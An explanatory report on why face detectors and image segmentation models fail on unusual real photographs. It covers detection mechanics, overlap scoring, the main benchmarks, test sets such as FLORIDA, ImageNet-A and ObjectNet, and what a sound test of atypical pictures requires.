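# Why face detectors and image segmentation models fail on unusual real photographs

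## How face detection and segmentation work, and what "out of distribution" means

Face detection finds the human faces in an image and marks each one with a rectangle. It is used in digital cameras and photo albums. Identifying whose face it is is a separate task, called face recognition. Segmentation, which is used in robotics, image editing and augmented reality, assigns the pixels of an image to objects or categories, so that each gets an outline (a mask) instead of a rectangle. For about a decade, the leading systems for both of these computer vision tasks have been neural networks that learn from large collections of annotated photographs.

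These models score very well on standard tests but fail on some unaltered photographs, such as a picture with forced perspective, a tangle of overlapping bodies, or an animal whose coat matches the ground. These failures affect later software, which usually works only on what the detector passes on. The review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) puts face detection at the start of virtually every system that reads expressions, so these systems can't read the expression on a face the detector misses.

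### From a photograph to a list of boxes

*Weave Mamba Fusion* (Kim and Jung, 2026) describes a small face detector called WeaveFace, whose stages are typical of current designs. The first part of the network turns a photograph's pixels into grids of numbers called feature maps, in which each cell summarises a patch of the picture. For a group photograph of 640 by 640 pixels, WeaveFace produces three grids, with 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. It places two square candidate boxes, called anchors, on every cell. The anchors are 16 and 32 pixels wide on the finest grid, 64 and 128 on the middle one, and 256 and 512 on the coarsest. The 8,400 cells therefore give 16,800 candidates, far more than the number of faces in the photograph.

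Before it scores the candidates, the network mixes information between the grids. A face 15 pixels tall contains very little evidence, and much of what identifies it is in its surroundings, such as a neck or a row of other heads. Kim and Jung developed a way of mixing that reaches distant parts of the picture. When they used it instead of simple addition, accuracy on the benchmark's hardest subset rose from 84.8 to 87.1 percent, a larger gain than on the easiest subset (92.9 to 94.3).

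For each candidate, the network then computes a score between 0 and 1 for "this is a face", a correction to the box's position and size, and the positions of five facial landmarks. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until these outputs agree with boxes that human annotators drew. In use, the detector discards every box that scores below a threshold, which Kim and Jung set at 0.5 in their example pictures. The right threshold depends on the detector. *Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (2026) uses 0.5 for RetinaFace, a common baseline detector, and 0.9 for the final stage of MTCNN, an older one. At a threshold of 0.5, a real face that scores 0.48 is discarded just like a patch of wall that scores 0.01, so the network may have found some evidence of a face even where the output shows none.

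Several neighbouring candidate boxes usually pass the threshold for the same face, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. The detector outputs the boxes that were kept.

The detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 examined windows all over the image. In each window, it measured contrasts between light and dark rectangles that its designers had specified, using a cascade of classifiers that rejected most windows early. Modern networks instead learn their own features from annotated examples. This lets them find turned, small and partly hidden faces that the older method mostly missed, but what they can find depends on those examples.

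### How much overlap counts as a hit

Suppression and scoring both measure the overlap between two boxes using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

If a true face box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 30 pixels too far to the right, the two share 70 × 100 = 7,000 square pixels. Together they cover 20,000 − 7,000 = 13,000, so the IoU is 7,000 / 13,000, or 0.54. If the prediction is 5 pixels further off, the shared area is 6,500, the joint area is 13,500 and the IoU is 0.48. For a sideways shift of *d* pixels, the IoU is (100 − *d*) / (100 + *d*). The usual rule, stated on the *Results* page of WIDER FACE, the main face benchmark, counts a detection as correct if its IoU with an annotated face exceeds 0.5. The 30-pixel shift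 therefore counts as correct and the 35-pixel shift does not, though a person looking at the two pictures would hardly care about the difference.

The same arithmetic explains how a detector can lose a face that it has found. Suppose two friends have their heads together, and their true boxes are each 100 pixels wide, with one 35 pixels to the right of the other. The network places both boxes perfectly and scores them 0.95 and 0.85. The boxes have an IoU of 0.48, so suppression at a threshold of 0.4, the value in Kim and Jung's examples, deletes the lower-scoring one. The remaining box doesn't count as a hit for the second friend's face either, because an IoU of 0.48 is too low.

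At 0.4, this happens to any two equal boxes side by side whose centres are less than about 43 pixels apart. Raising the threshold to 0.6 shrinks that distance to 25 pixels and would keep both friends. *MogFace* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.6 for its detector. But at 0.6, two boxes on the same face that are 30 pixels apart also both survive, and one of them counts as a false alarm. No single value works for every picture, because the rule uses only rectangles and scores, which don't show whether two boxes contain one person or two.

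*Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* ran three ready-made detectors on two photograph collections and counted their detections. The counting error grew with the number of faces in all six combinations of detector and collection. The experiment does not isolate suppression as the cause, since faces in a crowd also tend to be small and partly hidden.

### Three kinds of segmentation

Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a category. In the photograph of the two friends, every pixel of either person gets the label "person", so the two form one region with no border between them. Instance segmentation produces a separate mask for each individual, so the model also has to find where one body ends and the next begins. Promptable segmentation returns a mask of whatever a user indicates with a click, a box or words, so the categories are not fixed in advance.

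Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) made promptable segmentation widely known in 2023, and SAM 2 extended it to video. Both take a point, a box or a rough mask and outline the single object it indicates. A click can be ambiguous. For example, a user who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the person wearing it. The newest version keeps SAM 2-style tracking, which handles this ambiguity by predicting three masks and choosing the one with the highest confidence. The model doesn't have to decide whether there is an object to outline, because the user has already decided that by clicking.

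SAM 3 removes that help. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, trained it to accept a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and to return a mask for every matching object in the picture. Its detector does not start from a fixed grid of anchors. It encodes the picture and the phrase together, and a set of learned "object queries" each propose one object, with a box, a mask and a match score. A separate component, the presence token, estimates from the whole image whether the named concept appears at all. The final score of each proposal is a product:

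score of proposal *i* = p(concept is present) × p(proposal *i* matches, given that the concept is present).

SAM 3 separates recognition from outlining because recognising what is in a scene depends on global context, while drawing an outline depends on local detail. Carion and colleagues found that the separation raised accuracy, especially when training included phrases for absent things. It also lets SAM 3 fail in a way that SAM does not. If the presence estimate for "cat" is 0.1, a proposal that fits a real cat with probability 0.9 scores only 0.09, and every other cat proposal in the picture is also multiplied by 0.1. SAM 3 may therefore miss a camouflaged animal altogether, whereas SAM can draw a bad outline around one.

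### What the scores measure

Most detection scores are based on precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of true faces that the detector found. A stricter confidence threshold raises precision but lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarises performance across all thresholds, so there is no need to choose one.

*LIMO* (2025), a hardware paper that also tests a face detector, describes a common scoring procedure: rank all detections by confidence, match them to true faces at an IoU of 0.5, plot precision against recall down the ranking, and average the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall. Suppose a photograph holds four faces and the detector reports five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth most confident are correct. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 0.75 up to a recall of three quarters. Beyond that it is zero,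 because the detector doesn't find the fourth face at any confidence threshold. The average is 0.68. Removing the false alarm in third place would raise it only to 0.73, because the missed face would still limit recall to three quarters.

Some studies average the AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a high score requires tighter boxes. This average is called AP50:95, and the AP at a threshold of 0.5 alone is called AP50. The two can differ a great deal for the same detector on the same pictures.

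The usual measure for semantic segmentation is mean IoU. A category's IoU is the number of pixels that the prediction and the ground truth (the human annotation) share, divided by the number that at least one of them includes. Mean IoU averages this over the categories, though work on promptable models often averages over individual objects instead. The choice matters when a model merges bodies. If a model covers two people of equal size with a single perfect outline, its semantic segmentation IoU for "person" is 1. In instance segmentation, however, the joint mask has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with each person, which does not exceed the threshold for a match, so the model has missed both people and added a false alarm.

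Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. SAM 3 reached a mask AP of 48.8 on LVIS, a benchmark with many object categories, without training on it. The previous best was 38.5. A face detector that scored 48.8 on the standard face benchmark would be far worse than other face detectors.

### WIDER FACE

*WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of 32,203 images with 393,703 annotated faces. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) calls it the de facto benchmark for face detection. It is also the main training set, so it affects both what detectors learn and how researchers judge them. Yang and colleagues chose about 60 kinds of event, such as festivals, searched Google and Bing for images of each, and removed near-duplicates and pictures without faces. They used 40 percent of the images for training, 10 percent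 for validation and 50 percent for testing, and kept the test annotations private.

Results come in three levels, Easy, Medium and Hard. Yang and colleagues set the levels by how often a generic tool for proposing object locations found the faces, which depends mostly on face size. Half of all faces in the collection are between 10 and 50 pixels tall. The levels are cumulative. *FA-RPN* (2018) notes that the Hard set includes the Medium and Easy faces, and *Robust Face Detection via Learning Small Faces on Hard Images* (2018) describes it as all faces taller than 10 pixels. A high Hard score therefore mostly means that a detector finds small faces. The annotators also marked atypical poses, which they defined as a head tilted sideways, up or down by more than 30 degrees, or turned by more than 90, but the three scores do not report these poses separately.

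None of the four detectors that Yang and colleagues tested in 2015 exceeded 75 percent AP on Easy or reached 30 percent on Hard. Viola–Jones did poorly in every setting. *RetinaFace* (Deng, 2020) reported 91.7 percent on the Hard test images. The best published results appear to be those of MogFace, from 2021, with 97.0, 96.2 and 92.6 percent on the three test levels. Liu and colleagues say that it led the official leaderboard. No validation score in Kim and Jung's October 2026 comparison is higher than MogFace's, and recent work like theirs aims at small models that need little computation. In the table below, the MogFace scores are from Liu and colleagues, and the MogFace model's size and all other figures are from Kim and Jung.

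| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MogFace | 97.7 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 85.3 |
| TinaFace | 97.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 38.0 |
| RetinaFace (ResNet-50) | 96.7 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 29.5 |
| WeaveFace | 94.3 | 92.8 | 87.1 | 0.34 |
| MTCNN | 85.1 | 82.0 | 60.7 | 0.12 |

*AP in percent on the WIDER FACE validation images.*

The MogFace and WeaveFace figures are a little higher than everyday use would produce, because both teams run the detector on each image at several sizes and merge the results. This takes time that a phone or camera may not have.

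### Training distribution, test distribution and shift

The training distribution is the process that produced the training data and could produce more like it. For WIDER FACE, that roughly means collecting event photographs from two search engines in the mid-2010s and having annotators draw boxes around the faces under one set of rules. The test distribution is the process that supplies the pictures on which someone uses or scores the model. On a benchmark, the two are the same by design because the images are split at random into training and test sets. A high score is therefore evidence that the model will do well on more pictures of the same sort.

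An input is out of distribution if the training process would yield it rarely or never. WIDER FACE, for example, contains a few upside-down heads but no face 3,000 pixels tall, because its images are about 1,000 pixels wide. Vesdapunt (2021), in *CRFace Confidence Ranker for Model Agnostic Face Detection Refinement*, reports that many detectors fail on very high-resolution (8K) images for this reason. Their largest anchor is typically 512 pixels. The network could in principle stretch a box to fit a larger face, but the classifier was never trained on faces that large and almost always suppresses them, even though a person can see them easily and in sharp detail.

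If *x* is the photograph and *y* is its correct annotation, the distribution is p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*), and either factor can change. If p(*x*) changes, the model receives different pictures, but the rules for annotating them stay the same. The same picture has a different correct annotation if p(*y* | *x*) changes.

Hospital photographs of newborns illustrate a change in the pictures. *InfantFace* (2026) compares three general detectors on several collections, without retraining them:

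| Detector | AP50, WIDER FACE | AP50, newborns |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| SCRFD | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| DSFD | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The drop is large, and largest for the oldest detector. The first column can't be compared directly with the official scores, because it has no Easy, Medium and Hard levels. Its 0.99 for DSFD is also higher than even the Easy score of 96.6 percent in Kim and Jung's table, so the test must have been easier. The newborns' pictures are ordinary on a neonatal ward, but they can still be "out of distribution" for a detector, because the term describes how a picture relates to a particular training set. In the rest of this report, an atypical photograph is one whose content, geometry or light is rare in ordinary photo collections. Atypical photographs and out-of-distribution ones often overlap.

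The rules for what counts as a correct answer can also change. Under WIDER FACE's rules, a coffee stain that resembles a smiling face is background, and a detector that ignores it is right. In *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024), annotators drew boxes around such patterns, so a detector that misses them makes an error. Conventions also differ on where a face ends. WIDER FACE's boxes enclose the forehead, chin and cheeks, and Yang and colleagues had to rescale the output of older detectors to fit that convention before they could score them fairly. Segmentation has more of these cases, since a mask for "mirror" may or may not include the frame. Carion and colleagues had three experts annotate their test images, and more than one reading can count as valid. When a model seems to fail on an unusual photograph, it is worth checking first whether its answer is wrong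 or just follows another convention.

Averages conceal failures of either sort when the pictures are rare. Overall recall is a weighted sum,

recall = (1 − *q*) × recall on typical faces + *q* × recall on atypical faces,

where *q* is the share of atypical faces. Let 1 face in 1,000 be atypical, and let a detector find every typical face and not one of the others. Its recall is 99.9 percent, only 0.1 percentage point below perfection. In the WIDER FACE validation images, with their 39,496 faces, the loss would amount to about 40 people. For comparison, MogFace's margins over its nearest rivals were between 0.2 and 0.5 points of AP, and its authors called them tremendous. A detector could gain that much on small faces in crowds, lose every atypical face, and still move up the leaderboard. On a test set that held only the atypical faces, its recall would be zero.

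## Which real photographs count as atypical, and how test sets of them are built

Overall scores hide failures on rare pictures, so researchers need a test set made up mostly of such pictures to see those failures. The choice of which pictures to include can change the score as much as switching models does. An atypical photograph must be an unmanipulated picture of a real scene and have rare content, geometry or light.

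### Altered, corrupted and generated pictures

The word "unmanipulated" excludes several kinds of picture that researchers also use to test vision models. One kind is the adversarially altered image, which an attacker makes by computing a small change to an ordinary picture's pixels that causes a particular model to answer wrongly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that most such images fool only models of the same family as the one attacked.

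Digitally corrupted images also start as ordinary pictures, but the damage isn't tailored to a model. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes a standard set of them, ImageNet-C. It contains test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object categories, altered with 15 types of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion. A photograph of a street in thick fog can be atypical, but adding computed fog to a photograph of a clear street produces a corrupted image. Generated images come from an image generator and show scenes that never took place.

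Some photographs are hard to classify as real or manipulated. High dynamic range (HDR) photography, for example, merges several exposures of the same scene, which can make a real landscape look artificial. It is more useful to ask whether the processing changed what is in the scene than to count all merging as manipulation. Many phones now merge exposures automatically, so the stricter rule would exclude a lot of everyday photography.

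The distinction matters because a model that handles one kind of difficult picture may not handle another. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several training methods on ResNet-50, a widely used network that names the main object in a picture. One method repaints the training pictures in the textures of artworks. It makes networks much more robust to synthetic corruptions, but it raised accuracy on the team's own collection of difficult real photographs by only 0.13 percentage points, from 2.17 percent. Training against adversarial alterations lowered accuracy to 1.68 percent. These figures are weak evidence because the team chose photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and differences so close to zero are hard to interpret.

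Newer models show more clearly that an encoder can do better than another on corrupted images but worse on real photographs taken from odd angles. *DINOv3* (2025) compares image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, DINOv2 has a lower error score than SigLIP 2 (24.1 against 30.0). But on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of household objects taken from odd angles, DINOv2 names 66.4 percent of the objects correctly and SigLIP 2 names 78.6 percent.

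### Rare, surprising, or hard to read

People use "atypical" in at least three senses. A picture can be rare in a model's training data, show something people don't expect, or be hard for people to interpret, so that they take a long time, disagree with one another or get it wrong.

The hospital photographs of newborns that lowered the face detectors' scores are atypical only in the first sense. A nurse would see the face at once and find nothing surprising. A "fire rainbow", a band of rainbow colours that ice crystals can produce in high cloud, surprises most people who see one, but they can easily tell that it is a coloured cloud. A holiday picture in which a tourist seems to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa has very odd geometry, but so many tourists have posted one that training sets collected from the web probably contain many.

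Photographs that surprise people can be more common in training data than ones that don't. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) note in *ObjectNet* that the big datasets draw on pictures people wanted to share, which biases them against many backgrounds, rotations and lighting conditions. Few people upload a photograph of a kitchen chair lying on its back, though it is an ordinary sight, but people copy and repost striking pictures. A collection of images that amaze people may therefore include many that a web-trained model was trained on and omit dull ones that it wasn't.

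The definition above is closest to the first sense, but it refers to ordinary photo collections instead of any one model's training data. This is because many companies don't publish their training data, and because whether a photograph counts as atypical would otherwise change with every new model. Researchers have to measure separately whether a photograph also surprises or confuses people, by showing it to them.

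### How forced perspective works

Forced perspective is a good example of atypical geometry because a single formula describes it. Light from an object passes through the lens and forms an image on the sensor. The object and the lens form one triangle, and the image and the lens form a smaller triangle of the same shape. For an object of height *H* at distance *Z*, and a camera whose lens has focal length *f*, the height of the image is therefore

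*h* = *f* × *H* / *Z*.

This formula holds for an upright object facing the camera at a distance much larger than the focal length. A person 1.8 m tall at 18 m and a 10 cm toy at 1 m both have a ratio *H* / *Z* of 0.1, so each would be 300 pixels tall in a camera whose focal length corresponds to 3,000 pixels. Their height in the image therefore can't distinguish them. The same is true of any two objects whose distances are in the same proportion as their sizes, here 18 to 1.

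In most photographs, other cues show how far away each object is. The ground runs continuously from the near object to the far one, the far one may be slightly blurred or hazy, and near things cover parts of distant things. To create the illusion, a photographer removes these cues. A low camera hides the ground in between, a small aperture keeps both objects sharp, and careful alignment places the distant person's feet exactly on the near person's palm. Small movements of the near object can spoil this alignment. Moving the toy 10 cm closer to the camera makes it 11 percent taller in the picture, while moving the distant person 10 cm changes their height by about half a percent.

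Parts of such a picture are ordinary for a face detector. A head takes up about an eighth of a person's height, so the distant person's head would be almost 40 pixels tall, a common size in WIDER FACE. But the surroundings are unusual, for example a finger as thick as the person's whole body. This could mislead a detector that relies on context, and a segmentation model could join the palm and the feet because they touch in the picture. These errors are possible given the geometry, but someone has to run models on such photographs to find out whether they occur.

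### FLORIDA: pictures that people find hard to believe

Borji (2023) built *FLORIDA*, the "Fake-looking Real Images Dataset", mainly to test whether software that detects fakes would wrongly reject real pictures. He searched the web for genuine photographs that people find hard to believe and gathered 795 from 17 web pages, many of them entertainment lists of photographs that readers "won't believe" are not edited. Only some of the pictures contain people. Borji names a dozen phenomena that may be behind them, including mirages, waterspouts, glowing algae, mirrors, long exposures, optical illusions and forced perspective, but doesn't give the number of pictures or the results for each. He also describes no check of his own that every picture is genuine.

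In the largest experiment, Borji uploaded 510 of the images by hand to two systems and recorded whether each system classified each image as real. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, classified 38.2 percent as real. A specialised detector of AI-generated images, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, classified about 67 percent as real. The detector's average confidence was also higher for "real" classifications than for "fake" ones.

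Bard refused to process 92 pictures that contain people, and Borji does not say whether these belong to the 510. The reported percentage fits 195 correct answers out of 510. If the 510 include the refused pictures, the refusals must have counted as errors, and Bard was right on 195 of the 418 pictures it processed. That is 47 percent, which is still poor but noticeably better than the reported percentage.

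A bigger problem is that every picture in the set is real, so a program that always answers "real" would score 100 percent, and one that rarely answers "fake" would also score well. To interpret the 67 percent, we would need to know how often the same detector labels ordinary photographs as real and how often it does so for fakes, but Borji reports neither rate. He was a little surprised that the detector did so well on images that look fake to people. Nobody had yet measured human performance on the set, so he proposed mixing it with fakes and asking people to tell them apart.

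Judging whether a picture is real is also a different task from finding a face or outlining an object in it. For those tasks, *FLORIDA* offers only demonstrations. Borji gave "several images" to the original 2023 version of SAM and drew a box around the object he wanted outlined. He chose scenes in which people overlap or partly hide one another and which are hard even for people to read. He shows a number of bad outlines and concludes that the model lacks a profound understanding of physical relationships in the real world. A handful of outlines is far too little evidence for that conclusion, and some of the errors may reflect an ambiguous request, because a box around one of two entangled people also contains parts of the other. Borji reports no IoU scores and no second attempt with a click or a tighter box.

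For faces, Borji tried a single online tool, the public demonstration of a commercial service called Betaface. It had trouble with faces partly covered by other faces, and it missed faces in some pictures. He doesn't say how many pictures he tried or how the tool performs on any standard benchmark. A strong detector of the same year might have found these faces.

Nobody has tested a simpler explanation for the missed overlapping faces on these pictures. The tool may have found both faces and then discarded one during non-maximum suppression. The final boxes would look the same either way. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by inspecting the candidate boxes before suppression, or by repeating the test with a higher overlap threshold. If the second face then appeared, the suppression step would be at fault.

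One photograph in the collection shows a woman whose upper and lower body do not seem to belong together. She is wearing black trousers against a black background, so you can't see the outline of her legs. Borji uses the photograph to argue that a model should be able to explain why a picture looks deceptive. The photograph also poses a more basic problem for segmentation, because the pixels contain no edge where the trousers and the background have the same brightness and colour. A model or human annotator has to infer the outline from knowledge of how legs are shaped, and two careful annotators could draw it differently.

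*FLORIDA* demonstrates that these failures exist, which takes only one clear example, but it can't show how often they occur. Five bad outlines could come from five attempts or five hundred, and "several" doesn't specify which. The systems are also old, as Google has since replaced Bard and Meta has released two further versions of SAM.

### ImageNet-A: pictures that a model gets wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues built the ImageNet-A test set by collecting real photographs that a model misclassifies, rather than by asking what surprises people. ImageNet-A tests classification, in which a model names the object in a picture but doesn't have to locate it, so its results don't apply directly to missed faces or bad outlines. But it is one of the best-documented examples of selecting pictures by model error, and the same method would have the same side effects on a face test.

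The team chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle rather than one breed of terrier for another. They downloaded pictures that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with these categories, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten different crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network named the object correctly in any crop or gave the correct answer more than 15 percent confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the categories selected clear pictures that showed only one category.

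Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the two networks got wrong, then cut these to 1,452 by limiting repeats of the same confusion. Students chose 80 of those, about one in a thousand of the original pictures. The finished set, across all categories, has 7,500 photographs. The researchers estimate that their students name about 90 percent of them correctly, so most are not hard for people. In one series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the network's answer changes between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

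The two filtering networks have an accuracy of zero on ImageNet-A by design, so their score doesn't measure how often they fail in general. Ordinary networks correctly name at least 90 percent of ordinary pictures in the same 200 categories, and the filter discarded 89 percent even of the downloaded dragonfly pictures. A near-zero score on ImageNet-A means that someone can find failures by searching through enough pictures.

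Selection by one model's errors also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose that models A and B are equally good, and each misnames 100 out of 1,000 photographs, 50 of which are the same. A researcher keeps only the 100 photographs that A got wrong. On these, A scores 0 percent and B scores 50 percent. If the researcher had used B as the filter, the scores would have been the other way round. In general, the score of B on A's errors is

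1 − P(B is wrong, given that A is wrong),

which depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are as well as on how good B is.

The published scores fit this pattern. A new ResNet-50 that the team trained, with the same design as the network used to select the pictures, scored 2.17 percent. AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, scored 1.77 percent, so the selection had removed almost all of ResNet-50's advantage. DeiT-base, which has a different design called a vision transformer, scored 28.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues took such gains as a sign that better architectures are a promising way to improve robustness. But some of the gain may come from DeiT making different mistakes from the network used to select the pictures. DeiT's training also included image-mixing methods that raised ResNet-50's score by a few points.

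The scores still show that networks of that generation failed on many of the same clean, unaltered photographs. The newly trained ResNet-50 failed on nearly 98 percent of the pictures in the set, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, did about as badly. If each network's errors came mostly from chance differences in its own training, the new ResNet-50 would have classified many of the pictures correctly.

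Filtering by error also concentrates wrong labels. Suppose 1 percent of the downloaded pictures carry a wrong tag. A competent network's predictions differ from nearly all of these tags, so nearly all of these pictures pass the filter, while only about 10 percent of the correctly tagged pictures do. About 9 percent of the remaining pictures then have wrong tags. Reviewers have to remove these by hand and may miss some.

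### ObjectNet: pictures taken to order

Barbu and colleagues commissioned new photographs instead of relying on human surprise or model errors. They asked online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, and a program randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. The worker's phone showed an animated box turning into the required position, then laid the box over the camera view so the worker could line up the object with it. Workers saw no example pictures, because examples might have led them to choose similar objects.

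In total, 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs. Almost half of the photographs failed the checks, often because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The final set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. It is easier than ImageNet in some ways, because the objects are near the centre and mostly unobstructed. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people named about 95 percent of the objects correctly. The pictures that people consistently got wrong showed an unusual example of an object or showed it from an angle that hid its shape.

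Six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the categories the two sets share. Nobody ran a model before deciding which pictures to include in ObjectNet, so this drop is free of the selection effect in ImageNet-A. Because the pictures represent a defined population, household objects in random positions, the drop can be used to estimate a failure rate for that population.

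Barbu and colleagues also used the recorded conditions to study what made the pictures difficult. For each category, they ranked the rooms, camera angles and rotations from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged over the categories. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for the room, 15 for the camera angle and 20 for the rotation. But ranking by results would produce a gap even if these conditions had no effect. Each category has only about 160 pictures, or 40 per room, so chance alone would put the best of four rooms roughly 10 to 15 points above the worst. The room may therefore matter much less than the 15-point gap suggests. The overall drop in accuracy does not depend on this ranking.

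ObjectNet pictures also differ from ImageNet pictures in style, since amateurs took them with phones in ordinary homes. This difference explains at most part of the drop in accuracy, because if it were the main obstacle, training on a few ObjectNet pictures should help a great deal. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures of the shared categories, its accuracy rose from 29 percent to 39 percent with eight pictures per category, and to 50 percent with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per category had added about 37 points on average. The test is limited, though, because retraining only the last layer leaves most of what the network has learned unchanged.

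### Where the scores stand now

Newer encoders have closed most of the gap on both test sets. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model trained on 5.4 billion web images with their accompanying text, then on 22 million captioned videos. The model names an object by comparing the picture with written category names, without training on ImageNet's labels. *DINOv3* instead tests this encoder and several others by adding a simple classifier to each and training it on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

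| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet (shared categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 6.1 | 29 |
| DINOv2, trained classifier | 87.3 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3, trained classifier | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| Perception Encoder, trained classifier | 89.3 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| Perception Encoder, category names only | 85.4 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| People (rough estimates) | – | 90 | 95 |

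*Percentage of pictures named correctly.*

On ImageNet-A, the best score has risen from about 2 percent for the first networks to 92.6 percent, slightly above the estimate for people. This may be higher than the 85.4 percent on ordinary photographs only because ImageNet-A has just 200 categories, and its makers avoided those that are easy to confuse. On ObjectNet, the best model is still about 7 points below people, and its score drops to 79.0 percent on all 313 categories, many of which are not in ImageNet.

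In the two rows for Perception Encoder, using a classifier trained on ImageNet gives better results on ordinary ImageNet pictures than using category names, but results 8 points worse on ObjectNet. Specialising on ImageNet may therefore reduce accuracy on other photographs, possibly because the classifier learns regularities of ImageNet pictures that don't hold elsewhere. However, the two rows come from different teams with different procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

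The new scores may also be a poor measure of how models handle unfamiliar pictures. ImageNet-A came from public websites, and the billions of web images used for training may well include some of its photographs. Perception Encoder's developers also tracked scores on both test sets while they developed their training recipe. They report that stronger random cropping, brightness changes and flipping added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Pictures that were out of distribution for the networks of 2019 may no longer be so for models of this size.

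### What a sound test needs

None of the three collections tests face detection or segmentation on many atypical photographs, but together they show what such a test would require.

The test set would also need ordinary photographs for comparison, matched as closely as possible to the atypical ones. A detector that misses 35 percent of the faces in forced-perspective pictures may be failing because of the perspective or because the faces are small. To find out, the photographer could take each picture again from a step to one side, which would break the alignment but hardly change the people, the light or the size of the faces. The difference between the two detection rates could then be attributed to the illusion. For overlapping faces, the photographer could take one picture of two friends with their faces overlapping and another with the same friends standing apart.

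The test would also need a human baseline on the same task, because people also fail on some photographs, and missing a face that no person can find is a different kind of failure. The existing baselines are weak. The 90 percent figure for ImageNet-A is an estimate for students who had memorised its categories, and the 95 percent figure for ObjectNet comes from seven people. Researchers should also report how long people looked, since an overlapping pair that looks like one two-headed person at a glance may be recognisable as two people after ten seconds.

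Next, the annotators have to agree on the right answers, which is difficult even for ordinary pictures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures contain objects from more than one category. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to non-experts. The team identified it by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

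The team trained its annotators but still had to revise the rules repeatedly during the work. At first, it asked them to mark every visible object. The results depended on how hard each person looked, because some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings. The team then asked annotators to mark only objects that stand out on first viewing. It also added special marks for toys and reflections after annotators asked whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. That question would come up often in a test of face detectors on unusual photographs, and the test's makers should answer it before they run any detector.

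Wrong labels also distort comparisons between models. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, by 5.1 points and that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet labels, by 0.05. The old labels had made the gap between them look larger than it was.

Volkov and colleagues extended the analysis to test sets that borrow ImageNet's categories. They counted how often two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer but contradicted the label. Among pictures on which the models agreed, this happened for 14.8 percent in ImageNet-A, compared with 2.6 percent in relabelled ImageNet pictures from the same categories. If bad labels explain the difference, at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures are mislabelled. The same calculation gives at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures in the shared categories.

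The calculation assumes that the two models give the same wrong answer equally often in both collections. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its makers chose pictures that models misclassify, and different models often make the same mistakes. The true number of bad labels could therefore be lower than the calculated minimum. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to treat the last few points below 100 percent as failures of the model.

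The makers of a test should also check that its pictures were not in the training data. Borji raised this worry about his own results, and it is serious for photographs that thousands of websites have copied. Barbu and colleagues forbid anyone to train on the ObjectNet pictures, and they put a red border one pixel wide around each one. Testers must remove the border before they run a model, but if the pictures end up in a training collection, the border makes them easy to identify. Neither measure helps if a company keeps its training data secret. The safest course is to take new photographs and test the models on them before publishing them.

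Finally, the test needs enough pictures. If a detector finds a share *p* of the faces in *n* independently chosen photographs with one face each, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

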